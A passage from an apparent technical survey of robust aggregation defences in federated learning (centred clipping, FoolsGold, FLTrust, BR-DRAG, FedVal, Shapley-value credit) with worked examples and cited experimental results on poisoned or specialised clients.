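No client can move the result by more than $\tau/n$, however extreme its update. In the example, starting from (1, 0) with a radius $\tau$ of 0.5 gives (0.86, 0.02). The eye hospitals now have some effect, though much less than in the honest average.

In the test without corrupted clients, centred clipping reached 98.78 percent, as good as averaging. In the copying test, it reached 91.5 percent, close to plain averaging. Its weakness is that someone has to choose the radius. If the radius is too large, the rule is just averaging, and if it is too small, the model hardly moves from $v$. The right value depends on how much honest clients differ, which the server can't observe. Karimireddy and colleagues used one simple formula throughout and left automatic tuning as an open problem. The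 later method that takes its length limit from each round's updates, described above, is one way to do this.

Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, counting itself:

$$y_k = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j=1}^{n-f} \Delta_{k:j},$$

where $\Delta_{k:j}$ is the $j$-th closest update to $\Delta_k$. The server then applies a robust rule to the mixed updates. In the example, each clinic's eight nearest updates are those of the six clinics, the harmful client and one eye hospital, which average to (0.85, 0.05). The harmful client has the same eight, so seven of the ten mixed updates are identical and the median is (0.85, 0.05).

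Allouah and colleagues compared mixing with bucketing on MNIST, with 17 clients, four of them corrupted, and Dirichlet $\alpha=0.1$. They ran five attacks against each rule. This is the accuracy under whichever attack did most damage, in percent:

| Rule | On its own | After bucketing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
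| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Averaging with no corrupted clients reached 98.0 percent accuracy. Every rule had its highest worst-case accuracy with mixing, while bucketing lowered the geometric median's worst-case accuracy. These figures are the highest accuracy each model reached during training, so they somewhat overstate the performance of all the methods.

Mixing requires the server to compare every pair of updates and to guess $f$. The guarantee is also weaker than the experiments suggest. Mixing turns a rule with coefficient $\kappa$ into one with coefficient at most $8f(\kappa+1)/(n-f)$. For a rule with $\kappa = 1$ and 100 clients, this bound is 0.33 if two clients are corrupted, a clear improvement, but 4 if 20 are corrupted, which is worse than the guarantee without mixing.

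### When clients agree too much

All the scores so far treat close agreement as a good sign. It can also mean that one person controls several clients, known as sybils, and has them push the model the same way. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, trained a model on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding a single digit. Adding one client with 1s labelled as 7s made the model misread 35.9 percent of 1s as 7s. Adding two raised this to 96.2 percent, because they outnumbered the only honest client that held any 1s.

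Multi-Krum did badly in this setting. It removed honest clients because their updates were far apart, while the sybils' updates were close together. In a later paper, *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, Fung and colleagues point out that the median and the trimmed mean also work only if the number of corrupted clients is limited, which is hard to guarantee when one attacker can register as many as they like.

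Their own method, FoolsGold, gives less weight to clients that resemble each other:

1. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far.
2. It computes the cosine similarity $c_{kj}$ between the totals of every pair of clients, and notes each client's highest similarity, $v_k$.
3. If $v_j$ is greater than $v_k$, it multiplies $c_{kj}$ by $v_k/v_j$. This step, called pardoning, reduces the penalty for an honest client that happens to resemble a sybil.
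4. Each client gets the raw weight $a_k = 1 - \max_j c_{kj}$, and the server rescales these so that the largest is 1.
5. The final weight is $\ln\frac{a_k}{1-a_k} + 0.5$, cut off at 0 and 1. Raw weights below about 0.38 become 0, and those above about 0.62 become 1.

FoolsGold does not need an estimate of how many clients are corrupted. In one test on MNIST, it largely stopped an attack by 990 sybils against ten honest clients. It did worst against a single attacker, which has no other attacker to resemble. In a single-attacker test on network-intrusion records, it wrongly penalised an honest client for resembling the attacker. Fung and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with a method that can catch a small number of attackers, such as Multi-Krum.

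FoolsGold relies on honest clients differing from one another, whereas Krum relies on them being similar. It fails badly on the ten updates from before. The six clinics send identical updates, so they all get a weight of 0, and so do the two eye hospitals. The harmful client has a similarity of 0.8 to the clinics, which pardoning lowers to 0.64, so its raw weight is 0.36 and its final weight is 0. The client with reversed labels isn't similar to any other client and gets a weight of 1. Only its update counts, so the model moves by (−1, 0).

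Real updates are rarely this alike, because clients train on random batches. Fung and colleagues tested ten honest clients and five sybils, varying how much their data overlapped, up to all honest clients having the same mix of classes. The attack succeeded on fewer than 1 percent of the targeted images in every case, but this figure doesn't show how much weight the honest clients lost. Most of their tests also left out the history in step 1. Over many rounds the noise from random batches averages out, so the history could make honest clients with similar data, such as two hospitals in one city that use the same scanner, look more alike.

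Using the history also requires the server to recognise returning clients, which rules out anonymous phones. The server has to store a total for each client and compare every pair of clients, which *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) identifies as a limit on scale. With 1,000 clients, there are 499,500 pairs.

CosDefense, from *Secure Federated Learning against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering*, also treats high similarity as suspicious, but it compares each client with the shared model instead of with other clients. It measures the cosine similarity between the last layer of each client's update and the last layer of the shared model, and flags clients that score much higher than average. An operator who combined such a test with Krum would need honest clients to be similar enough to pass Krum without being so similar that the test flags them.

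### Learning what normal agreement looks like

One way round this conflict is to measure how similar honest clients usually are and flag departures in either direction. Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, do this with the last layer of each client's gradient. During a number of "safe rounds" at the start, the server computes cosine similarities between clients, splits the clients into two clusters, and treats the larger, denser cluster as honest. It records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of that cluster's similarities. In later rounds it accepts a client with similarity score $c_k$ only if

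$$\frac{|c_k - \mu|}{\sigma} \le z,$$

where $z$ is a fixed threshold.

The tests used 50 clients with Dirichlet $\alpha = 0.5$, and the corrupted clients relabelled one class as another. The main measure was recall on that class, the share of its examples that the finished model classified correctly. On network-traffic records, with a quarter of the clients corrupted and five safe rounds, GShield kept recall at 76.8 percent, while Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and a clustering defence called FLAME all fell below 1 percent. On pictures of clothing the difference was much smaller, with 92.3 percent for GShield and 80.5 to 88.8 percent for the other defences. With 15 safe rounds, GShield reached 94.0 percent and FLAME 93.7 percent.

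The corrupted clients in these tests joined only after the safe rounds were over, which made GShield's task easier. A real operator can't be sure that the safe rounds are free of corrupted clients. If the federation has a few honest specialists, they may also land in the smaller cluster during the safe rounds, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ then reflect only the general clinics. Sameera and colleagues measured the accuracy of the finished model but not how many honest clients the filter rejected, so their results don't show how often this happens.

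SpectralKrum, the filter by Tripathi and colleagues mentioned earlier, takes its idea of normal from the model's own path. The server keeps the last 50 combined updates and finds the main directions in which they vary, which form the columns of a matrix $U$. It projects each new update onto these directions and runs Krum's selection on the shorter vectors that result. Of the updates selected, it averages those for which the part left over,

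$$\lVert \Delta_k - UU^\top \Delta_k \rVert,$$

is below a threshold set from past rounds.

When two of the ten clients in each round were corrupted, SpectralKrum averaged 46.4 percent accuracy across all the settings, compared with 53.1 for the geometric median and 52.4 for the trimmed mean. It wasn't the best method in any setting. It scored 39.0 percent against relabelled data, compared with 57.1 for the geometric median, and 44.5 percent with no attack, compared with 57.8. It was also the slowest method, taking 1.3 seconds per round, while the geometric median took 0.08.

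Its design disadvantages clients with specialized data. If earlier rounds left out the eye hospitals, the combined updates contain little trace of the rare disease. The hospitals' updates then lie mostly outside the known directions, so the filter leaves them out again.

### Measuring the breadth of an update

Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy*, avoid comparing clients with a centre, since a useful update may differ from the average. They score how evenly each update spreads over the classes. Let $M$ be the update to the model's last layer, with one row per class. The server computes the matrix $MM^\top$, divides it by the sum of its diagonal entries, and finds its eigenvalues $p_1, \dots, p_C$, which add up to one. The score is the spectral entropy

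$$S = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j.$$

Late in training, each eigenvalue roughly corresponds to the share of the update that concerns one class. An update spread evenly over ten classes scores $\ln 10$, or 2.30. One spread evenly over two classes scores 0.69, and one that concerns a single class scores 0.

To test the score, Ukaye and colleagues had each client train alone and measured its accuracy on a common test set. They then correlated that accuracy with the weight each client got from its score.

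| Data | Cosine to the average update | Spectral entropy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-100, $\alpha=0.1$ | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| FEMNIST, divided by writer | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| FedISIC, skin images divided by source | 0.88 | 0.82 |

Entropy did much better than the cosine on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but was only a weak indicator on FEMNIST. Weighting clients by entropy made little difference to the shared model in most settings. On CIFAR-10 with $\alpha=0.1$, accuracy was 75.8 percent with entropy weighting and 76.4 percent with equal weights. The largest gain was on FedISIC, where accuracy rose from 51.3 to 55.6 percent.

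A client's accuracy when training alone is a questionable measure of its value to the federation. A hospital with only scans of a rare disease would have low entropy and do badly on a general test set, however much its scans would improve the model. These tests also used only honest clients. Random labels spread a client's examples over many classes, so a client with bad labels might score well. Someone would have to test this before using entropy to detect corruption.

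### Comparing how models process the same inputs

Two models can have different parameters and still process inputs in much the same way. In *Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence*, Pérez-Corral, Mestre and colleagues (2026) therefore run each client's model on a fixed set of 128 probe inputs and record which units in each layer are active for each input. Two inputs that activate the same units have an affinity of 1, and two that differ in one unit out of four have an affinity of 0.75.

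The server makes a table of these affinities for every pair of probe inputs, one table per layer, and measures how far the client's tables are from the shared model's. It adds up the distances over the layers, giving less weight to later layers when earlier ones already differ. This produces a divergence $D_k$ for each client, which the server compares with the others' in the same round:

$$z_k = \frac{D_k - \text{median}(D)}{\text{MAD}(D)}.$$

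MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between a client's divergence and the median divergence. If the median is 2.0 and the MAD is 0.1, a client with a divergence of 3.0 has a $z_k$ of 10.

In tests on clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, one of ten clients had images altered by noise, rotation or blur, and the others differed moderately ($\alpha=1$). The altered client had a clearly higher $z_k$ than the others throughout training. But when all clients were honest and differed strongly ($\alpha=0.1$), some of them also diverged persistently from the rest. Pérez-Corral and colleagues did not test wrong labels and left deliberate attacks to future work.

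The probe inputs don't need labels, but the server must still obtain them. In these tests, they were a representative sample of the data. If the probe set contains no scans of the rare disease, the divergence can't show what an eye hospital's model has learned about it.

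## Scoring clients against data the server trusts

The probe inputs in the last test needed no labels. If a server also has correct labels for some examples, it can use them as a root dataset, training the model on them and comparing each client's update with its own. Or it can use them as a validation set to test the clients' models. Either way, the scores can still work when most clients are corrupted, but they depend on what the server's examples contain.

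### Collecting the data

The dataset can be small. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) needed only about 100 examples in *FLTrust*, which a company could pay people to label. They also mention that Google had its employees type on Gboard to create such a dataset for predicting the next word. An organisation that trained a first version of the model on its own data may have kept clean examples from that stage, as Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) did in *Federated Art Chase*. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also suggest using data that an institution already owns and examples that people have agreed to share, in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*. They recommend checking the data regularly for duplicates, outliers and wrong labels. If no server has data, a trusted client could take over the server's role, as Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025)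 suggest in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*.

Each source has its own bias. Google's employees probably don't type like its customers, and one hospital's scans reflect that hospital's patients. Labelling can also be expensive, since a retinal scan takes a specialist's time, whereas almost anyone can label a handwritten digit. Soltani and colleagues call it a strong assumption that the server has any test data, and impracticable in many settings.

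The root dataset must also be clean. Cao and colleagues concede that their method may fail if an insider tampers with the dataset or if the operator copies poisoned data from a stranger's web page. They respond that 100 examples are few enough for the operator's own staff to produce and label.

### Representative of what?

According to Cao and colleagues, a root dataset works as long as its distribution does not differ too much from that of the clients' data as a whole. An operator who can't see the clients' data can't measure that difference. In their main experiments, they drew the root examples at random from the clients' own clean data and then removed them from the clients, which no real server could do.

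Even a perfect random sample may miss rare cases. If a disease appears in 1 percent of scans, a random sample of 100 scans has a 37 percent chance of including no case of it. It takes about 300 scans to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

The clients' overall mix isn't always the right target either. If the operator builds the dataset to reflect other patients the model will serve, an honest client with typical data could get a mediocre score.

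### Comparing updates with the server's own

FLTrust, the method of Cao and colleagues, works as follows in each round.

1. The server sends out the model, and the clients train it as usual.
2. The server trains the same model on its root dataset, with the same settings as the clients, which gives the root update $\Delta_0$.
3. The server gives each client a trust score, which is the cosine similarity between its update and the root update, with negative values set to zero:

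$$T_k = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\Delta_k \cdot \Delta_0}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert\, \lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}\right).$$

4. The server rescales every client's update to the length of the root update.
5. The server averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score, and moves the model by a multiple of the result:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j} \sum_k T_k\, \frac{\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\, \Delta_k .$$

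The server uses the root update as the reference for direction and length but leaves it out of the average. The formula also omits the number of examples each client reports, so a client gains nothing by overstating it. But a hospital with 10,000 scans then gets the same weight as a clinic with 100 if their scores are equal.

The 2020 experiments tested the method without some of these steps. On MNIST with no attack, the full method misclassified 5 percent of test images, and the error rose to 28 percent when negative cosines kept their sign. In the attack tests, 20 of the 100 clients were malicious. When the server skipped the rescaling, one attack with oversized updates raised the error to 94 percent.

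We can apply the scores to the ten updates from the previous section, using a root update of length 1. The first parameter matters for common eye diseases and the second for a rare one. The average of the honest updates is (0.75, 0.25).

| Root update | General clinics | Eye hospitals | Harms the rare class | Reversed labels | Combined update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | (0.98, −0.07) |
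| (0.95, 0.32) | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0 | (0.89, 0.04) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0 | (0.80, 0.16) |

The first row uses a root dataset with only common diseases. The eye hospitals get no weight, and the model gets worse at recognising the rare disease, just as it did when the server weighted clients by their cosine to the median. In the third row, the eye hospitals rank above the harmful client, and the combined update is much closer to the honest average.

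In the second row, the root update points in the same direction as the honest average, so the root dataset represents the honest clients perfectly. Yet the harmful client still scores higher than the eye hospitals. If every scan moves the model by the same amount, the eye hospitals score higher than the harmful client only when more than a third of the root scans show the rare disease, although only a quarter of the honest clients specialise in it. To protect specialists, the operator may have to over-represent rare cases in the root dataset, which requires knowing which rare cases exist.

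### When the root dataset is biased

Cao and colleagues tested this kind of bias by drawing more and more of the 100 root images from one class. The table shows the error on MNIST when all 100 clients had the same mix of digits. In the attack tests, 20 clients were malicious and either trained on consistently wrong labels or sent updates optimised against FLTrust.

| Share of root images from one class | No attack | Wrong labels | Attack optimised against FLTrust |
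|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (representative) | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 40% | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| 60% | 5% | 5% | 12% |
| 80% | 5% | 78% | 90% |
| 100% | 34% | 84% | 90% |

When one digit makes up 80 percent of the root dataset, there are still about two images of each of the other digits, and without an attack the model is almost as good as with a representative root dataset. An operator who tested the system with honest clients would have little reason to suspect the root data. But when a fifth of the clients have wrong labels, the same system misclassifies 78 percent of the test images.

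A biased root dataset can do more harm when clients' data differ. When about half of each client's images came from one digit, a root dataset with a single class led to an error of 80 percent without any attack, compared with 34 percent in the table. On CIFAR-10, a root dataset with 80 percent of its images from one class was enough to make the model no better than random guessing, also without an attack.

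The theory behind FLTrust does not cover this problem, because it assumes that the root dataset and every client's data are random samples from the same distribution. Under that assumption, Cao and colleagues proved a limit on how far the final model can be from the best one, however many clients are malicious. The limit grows with the square root of the number of parameters and shrinks only with the square root of the number of root examples, so it is very loose for a network with a million parameters and 100 root examples.

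Rassou and Gonzalez (2026), in *FoggyTrust*, started from the official FLTrust code and could not reproduce the high CIFAR-10 accuracy reported in 2020. They suspect the original experiments used an undisclosed starting model or preparation step.

### Separate root datasets for different groups

Rassou and Gonzalez argue that a single root dataset can't represent clients that differ greatly. They divide the clients into groups with similar data and give each group its own root dataset. FLTrust combines the updates within each group, and the server then averages the groups' results.

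In the ten-update example, suppose the eye hospitals form one group, with a root update of (0, 1), and everyone else forms another, with a root update of (1, 0). The eye hospitals now get full trust. Their group's result is (0, 1) and the other group's is (0.98, −0.07), so the average weighted by number of clients is (0.78, 0.14). The harmful client would gain nothing by joining the eye hospitals' group, because its cosine to (0, 1) is negative.

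The approach needs more trusted data. On MNIST with ten groups, accuracy was 96 percent when each group had 100 root images and 79 percent when the groups shared 100 between them. The operator must also know which clients belong together. In the tests on standard image collections, the researchers grouped clients by their most common class. A real server has no access to that information, though location or type of hospital might be a usable substitute.

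They also tried the method on wildlife-camera photographs from a semi-desert, a savanna and a grassland in Africa. Plain FedAvg did best in all three of their settings, including the two with attacks. An attack designed to defeat the trimmed mean cut FLTrust's accuracy from 64 to 43 percent, while the grouped version's fell only from 65 to 60 percent. The models trained for only 200 rounds, so these figures don't show how the methods would compare after full training. But they do suggest that a defence can reduce accuracy more than the attack it is meant to stop.

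### Correcting updates instead of discounting them

FLTrust gives an update at right angles to the root update no weight at all. Xiao and colleagues propose a method called BR-DRAG that keeps every update but pulls it towards the root update:

$$v_k = (1-\lambda_k)\,\frac{\lVert \Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert \Delta_k\rVert}\,\Delta_k + \lambda_k \Delta_0, \qquad \lambda_k = c\,(1-\cos_k).$$

Here $\cos_k$ is the cosine similarity between the two updates, and $c$ sets the strength of the pull. The experiments used $c = 0.5$. The server averages the corrected updates with equal weights.

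With a root update of (1, 0), the eye hospitals' updates change from (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5), which keeps half of what they learned about the rare disease. The harmful client's update becomes (0.82, −0.54). The update from the client with reversed labels points directly away from the root update, so its $\lambda_k$ is 1 and the server replaces it with a copy of the root update. The average of all ten updates is (0.88, 0.05), which slightly improves the model on the rare disease, whereas FLTrust made it worse. With a root update of (0.8, 0.6), the average is (0.76, 0.26), almost the same as the honest average.

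The drawback of BR-DRAG is that the root dataset has more influence than it does under FLTrust. FLTrust uses the dataset only to decide how much each client counts, while BR-DRAG includes the root update in the average and gives it a larger share as more clients disagree with it. If most clients are corrupted and their updates point the wrong way, the server is largely training on its own data.

Xiao and colleagues tested BR-DRAG with 40 clients, 30 percent of them malicious, and a root dataset of 3,000 examples. When the malicious clients reversed their updates on CIFAR-10, BR-DRAG was 13.4 and 9.8 percentage points more accurate than FLTrust at two levels of heterogeneity. In other tests, BR-DRAG did about as well with 5 percent of its root data corrupted as FLTrust did with clean root data. It also beat FLTrust when its own root dataset lacked three classes.

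These comparisons probably overstate BR-DRAG's advantage, because the paper doesn't use FLTrust's original formula. The paper's version replaces each accepted update with a vector in the root update's direction, which discards anything the client learned that wasn't already in the server's data. In a separate test, Xiao and colleagues kept the clients' directions and weighted them by trust score, and BR-DRAG still did better. But that version divides by the number of clients instead of the sum of their scores, so it takes shorter steps than the original FLTrust when scores are low.

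### Trust scores in a model that already works

Perifanis and Pavlidis used federated learning only to adjust a finished model, which may be more typical of current practice. They first trained a network centrally to recognise ten kinds of sketches, such as circles, stars and clouds. Ten clients with different data then retrained its last layer for 50 rounds. The root dataset was 1,000 sketches left over from the first stage.

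Some clients planted a backdoor to make the model classify any sketch with a certain mark as a donut. The table shows how often the backdoor worked after 50 rounds.

| Malicious clients | Backdoor works, FedAvg | Backdoor works, FLTrust | Average score, honest | Average score, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 21.9% | 1.8% | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 5 of 10 | 31.3% | 4.0% | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| 10 of 10 | 54.7% | 50.2% | – | 0.25 |

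Every client, honest or malicious, had a positive score in every round, so FLTrust never excluded any of them. Even honest clients' updates agreed only loosely with the root update, perhaps because the researchers had given clients the sketches that the model found hardest. With three malicious clients, FLTrust reduced their share of the weight only from 34 to 18 percent, yet it cut the backdoor's success rate by more than 90 percent. Perifanis and Pavlidis conclude that the rescaling must have helped too. The backdoor was still slowly gaining strength when training ended. With five malicious clients, its success rate rose from 3 to 4 percent in the last ten rounds.

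Partly corrupted clients are hard to identify from their scores. In another test, clients labelled all their circles as donuts. Five such clients scored 0.29 on average, the highest of any malicious group, because circles were a small part of their data and the rest of their training was sound.

The set-up favoured FLTrust because the root data came from the same source as the images used to evaluate the finished model, and the malicious clients did not try to raise their scores. Each test also ran only once.

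### Testing the clients' models

A validation set lets the server measure directly whether an update helps. If $L_V(w)$ is the average loss of model $w$ on the validation set, the simplest score is the fall in loss when the server applies one client's update alone:

$$s_k = L_V(w_t) - L_V(w_t + \Delta_k).$$

For a small update, this is approximately

$$s_k \approx -\nabla L_V(w_t)\cdot \Delta_k,$$

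which is largest when the update is long and points the way the server would itself move the model. A validation score is therefore closely related to FLTrust's cosine, and a disease that is missing from the server's data is invisible to both. They differ when updates are large. An update can point the right way and still go so far that the loss rises, which the cosine can't show.

Accuracy is a coarser measure than loss. On 100 images, it can change only in steps of one percentage point, and one client among many seldom changes it by that much.

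In a leave-one-out test, the server combines the updates with and without one client and compares the two models. Soltani and colleagues describe one such rule, Reject on Negative Influence (RONI), which discards a client if the difference falls below a threshold. They report that it is used with clients that have similar data.

The eye hospital shows what can go wrong when clients are not similar. Suppose the validation set has 95 common cases and five of the rare disease. The current model gets 90 of the common cases right and none of the rare ones, so its accuracy is 90 percent. With the eye hospital's update, the model recognises two of the five rare cases, but it also wrongly detects the disease in some healthy eyes and gets only 87 common cases right. Accuracy falls to 89 percent. A rule that requires every update to improve accuracy rejects this one, although it is the first to help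 the model recognise the disease. If no single round of the hospital's training improves the model more than this, the rule will reject the hospital every time.

A looser threshold, such as a loss of two points, would admit the hospital, but it would also admit any corrupted client that does less than two points of damage per round.

### Sharing the credit among clients

Leave-one-out tests also undervalue clients whose data overlap. Suppose clinics A and B hold much the same scans and C is an eye hospital. Training on A, B or both raises accuracy on the server's test set by 30 percentage points. Training on C alone raises it by 6, and training on C with either or both clinics raises it by 42. Leaving out one clinic doesn't change accuracy, because the other makes up for it, so A and B each score 0 while C scores 12. But leaving out both clinics would reduce the gain from 42 points to 6.

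The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, avoids this by averaging what a client adds over every order in which the clients could join:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 0 | 12 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 0 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 30 | 12 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 30 | 12 |
| C, A, B | 36 | 0 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 36 | 6 |
| **Average** | **16** | **16** | **10** |

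The three values add up to the full gain of 42 points. In general, for a set $N$ of $n$ clients, the value of client $k$ is

$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the gain from training on the clients in $S$.

The server needs $v$ for every possible group of clients. Counting the empty group, there are 8 groups for 3 clients, 1,024 for 10, and about $10^{30}$ for 100. Soltani and colleagues describe several shortcuts, such as sampling a limited number of orders or combining the updates that clients have already sent instead of retraining for each group. In a federation that selects only some clients per round, the simplest version gives the others no credit for that round, so two clients with identical data can end up with different values. A later version estimates the missing values of $v$ from the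 ones the server has.

A Shapley value divides credit among the clients for performance on the server's test set, so it is only as good as that set. If the set had no cases of the rare disease, C would get little or no credit, whatever order the clients joined in.

### Ranking clients by loss on the server's data

An approach that needs less computation is to test each client's model once and keep the best. An early rule removed a fixed number of clients with the highest losses in every round. Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, object that the server doesn't know how many to remove, and that the number changes from round to round because the server selects clients at random. If a fifth of a large population is malicious and ten clients take part in each round, two will be malicious on average, but about a third of rounds will have more than two. An operator who removes four clients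 per round to be safe will usually remove honest ones too, and may remove the same unusual clients every time.

Two methods from 2025 use the clients' losses to determine how many clients to keep. Kritharakis and colleagues split the clients into a low-loss group and a high-loss group with a standard clustering algorithm and average only the low-loss group. On CIFAR-10, with five of ten clients malicious, accuracy stayed at about 65 percent under three kinds of attack, compared with 67 percent without an attack. Plain averaging fell to 32 percent when the malicious clients had wrong labels. The algorithm always produces two groups, even when every client is honest. Discarding one group did little harm in these tests because every client had the same mix of classes. But if eight honest clinics had losses near 0.4 and two honest eye hospitals had losses near 0.9, the method would discard the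 hospitals.

The second method, from Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *FedGreed*, starts with the model that has the lowest loss on the server's data. It adds the next-best model to the average, tests the result, and continues until the loss stops falling. Here the researchers did vary the clients' data. These are average accuracies on CIFAR-10 with five of ten clients malicious:

| Clients' data | Method | No attack | Wrong labels | Noisy updates |
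|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately different ($\alpha=1$) | FedGreed | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| | Plain average | 65% | 31% | 11% |
| Very different ($\alpha=0.1$) | FedGreed | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| | Plain average | 50% | 26% | 11% |

When clients' data differed moderately, FedGreed lost little accuracy under either attack. When the data differed greatly and malicious clients sent noisy updates, it did no better than guessing. On pictures of clothing, under these same conditions, only three malicious clients reduced FedGreed's accuracy to 19 percent, while Multi-Krum, which scores clients by agreement, reached 80 percent.

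Kritharakis and colleagues explain that when clients differ so much, a single honest client's model may make hardly any progress on the server's data, so its loss looks like a malicious client's. As a rough example, suppose an honest client has only two of ten classes and its model gives each of the other eight a probability of 0.001. Its loss on examples from those eight is 6.9, so its average loss on a balanced validation set is at least 5.5. A model that guesses uniformly, giving every class a probability of one tenth, has a loss of 2.3 and ranks higher. Averaging the models of several such honest clients might produce one that covers all ten classes, but FedGreed ranks each model separately and may stop before combining them.

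### Scoring each class separately

Valadi and colleagues designed FedVal to recognise a client that is good at something the others are bad at. The server measures each client's loss on every class in the validation set and computes the score

$$S_k = \sum_c \left[\max\!\left(1,\Big(\frac{\bar L_c}{\bar L}\Big)^{s_2}\right) \frac{s_1\,(\bar L_c - L_{c,k})}{\mathrm{MAD}_c} + C s_1\right].$$

$L_{c,k}$ is client $k$'s loss on class $c$, $\bar L_c$ is the clients' average loss on that class, and $\bar L$ is their average loss over the whole validation set. $\mathrm{MAD}_c$ is the typical deviation from the class average. A client gains points on a class where its loss is below average and loses points where it is above. The first factor makes classes count more when the clients do badly on them as a group. The constant $C$ gives an average client a positive score, and each client's weight is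 its share of the total score.

Suppose two clinics, an eye hospital and a client with a ruined model have these losses:

| Client | Loss, common cases | Loss, rare disease | FedVal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 0.2 | 2.4 | 22% |
| Clinic B | 0.2 | 2.4 | 22% |
| Eye hospital | 0.4 | 0.4 | 51% |
| Ruined model | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5% |

The weights use $s_1$, $s_2$ and $C$ all set to 3, the paper's starting values, and a validation set with as many rare cases as common ones. If only 5 percent of the validation cases were rare and the server ranked clients by average loss, the eye hospital would have a loss of 0.40 and the clinics 0.31, so the hospital would rank third.

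In practice, FedVal adds a similar term for the overall loss. Each round, the server also tries several values of $s_2$ and keeps the one that gives the combined model the lowest validation loss. In the 2023 experiments, FedVal raised accuracy on under-represented classes from 32 to 53 percent and withstood attacks by 80 percent of the clients. Ten validation examples per class were enough for much of this protection.

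The method solves the eye hospital's problem only if someone knows that the rare disease exists, defines it as a class and finds about ten labelled scans of it for the server. Valadi and colleagues built a balanced validation set because they wanted a model that did equally well on every class. If the operator labels all diseased eyes "diseased", the common diseases will far outnumber a few cases of the rare one, and the hospital will lose its advantage.

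### Why validation accuracy misses backdoors

Tests on ordinary examples can't reliably find a backdoor, because the validation set normally has none of the inputs that trigger it. In the sketch experiments by Perifanis and Pavlidis, five malicious clients out of ten made the backdoor work 31 percent of the time under FedAvg, while accuracy on ordinary sketches fell by 0.54 points. That drop amounts to 27 more mistakes on their 5,000 test images, or about half a mistake on a validation set of 100.

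A backdoor attack may even raise accuracy on ordinary images. In one of the 2020 tests by Cao and colleagues, a backdoor under FedAvg worked on every image it targeted, while the error on ordinary MNIST images fell from 4 to 2 percent. The researchers suspect the malicious clients' additional training images made the data more varied. In a leave-one-out test on ordinary images, those clients might have scored as the most useful in the federation.

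FLTrust blocked the same backdoor completely, but it did so by limiting the length of the updates as well as judging their direction. Valadi and colleagues cite research in which attacks got past cosine-based defences by changing only a few important parameters, which can leave the cosine almost unchanged.

### Does a server with good data still need clients?

Training with clients can work better than training only on the server's own data, even when those data are clean and representative. Cao and colleagues compared the two on MNIST with clients whose data differed. A model trained only on the 100 root images misclassified 21 percent of test images. FLTrust, with the same root images and 100 clients, misclassified 5 percent, and no more than 6 percent when 20 of the clients were malicious. A hundred images are too few to train the model well, but they are enough to estimate roughly which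 way it should move.

Including the server's own update in the average, with a trust score of 1, didn't help either. The error rose from 5 to 7 percent without an attack and reached 94 percent under the attack optimised against FLTrust.

The objection is stronger when the server has a lot of data. Perifanis and Pavlidis trained their sketch model on 40,000 images before any client took part. Fifty rounds of federated training with honest clients then raised its accuracy on the clients' own training sketches from 90.3 to 91.5 percent. Its accuracy on the server's images, which came from the first stage of training, barely changed, going from 97.66 to 97.64 percent.

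## Judging clients when only the sum of their updates is visible

When secure aggregation hides individual updates, the server can still test the combined model after every round, and it often knows which clients took part.

Suppose three clients train two at a time. With A and B, the model's accuracy on the server's test set rises by 2 points. With A and C it also rises by 2, and with B and C it falls by 2. If each client has a fixed effect and the effects simply add, then

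$$A+B=2, \qquad A+C=2, \qquad B+C=-2.$$

The server can add the three equations and halve the result to get $A+B+C=1$. This gives it the scores $A=3$, $B=-1$ and $C=-1$ without seeing any client's individual update.

### Inferring quality from round results

Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, write the general problem as

$$v = Pq + e,$$

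where $v$ lists the improvement in each round, $P$ records who took part, $q$ contains the clients' unknown qualities and $e$ is noise. The server needs at least as many rounds as clients, and the groups have to vary. If everyone takes part in every round, the equations are all the same and the server learns only the total.

Solving the equations also requires rounds to be comparable, and they aren't, because a model improves quickly at first and slowly later. To correct for this, the server would need to know how fast the model should be improving, which depends on the qualities it is trying to find. Pejó and colleagues therefore compare only neighbouring rounds, using three rules:

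- **The Good.** If a round improves the model more than the previous round did, each of its clients gets +1.
- **The Bad.** If a round improves the model less than the next round does, each of its clients gets −1.
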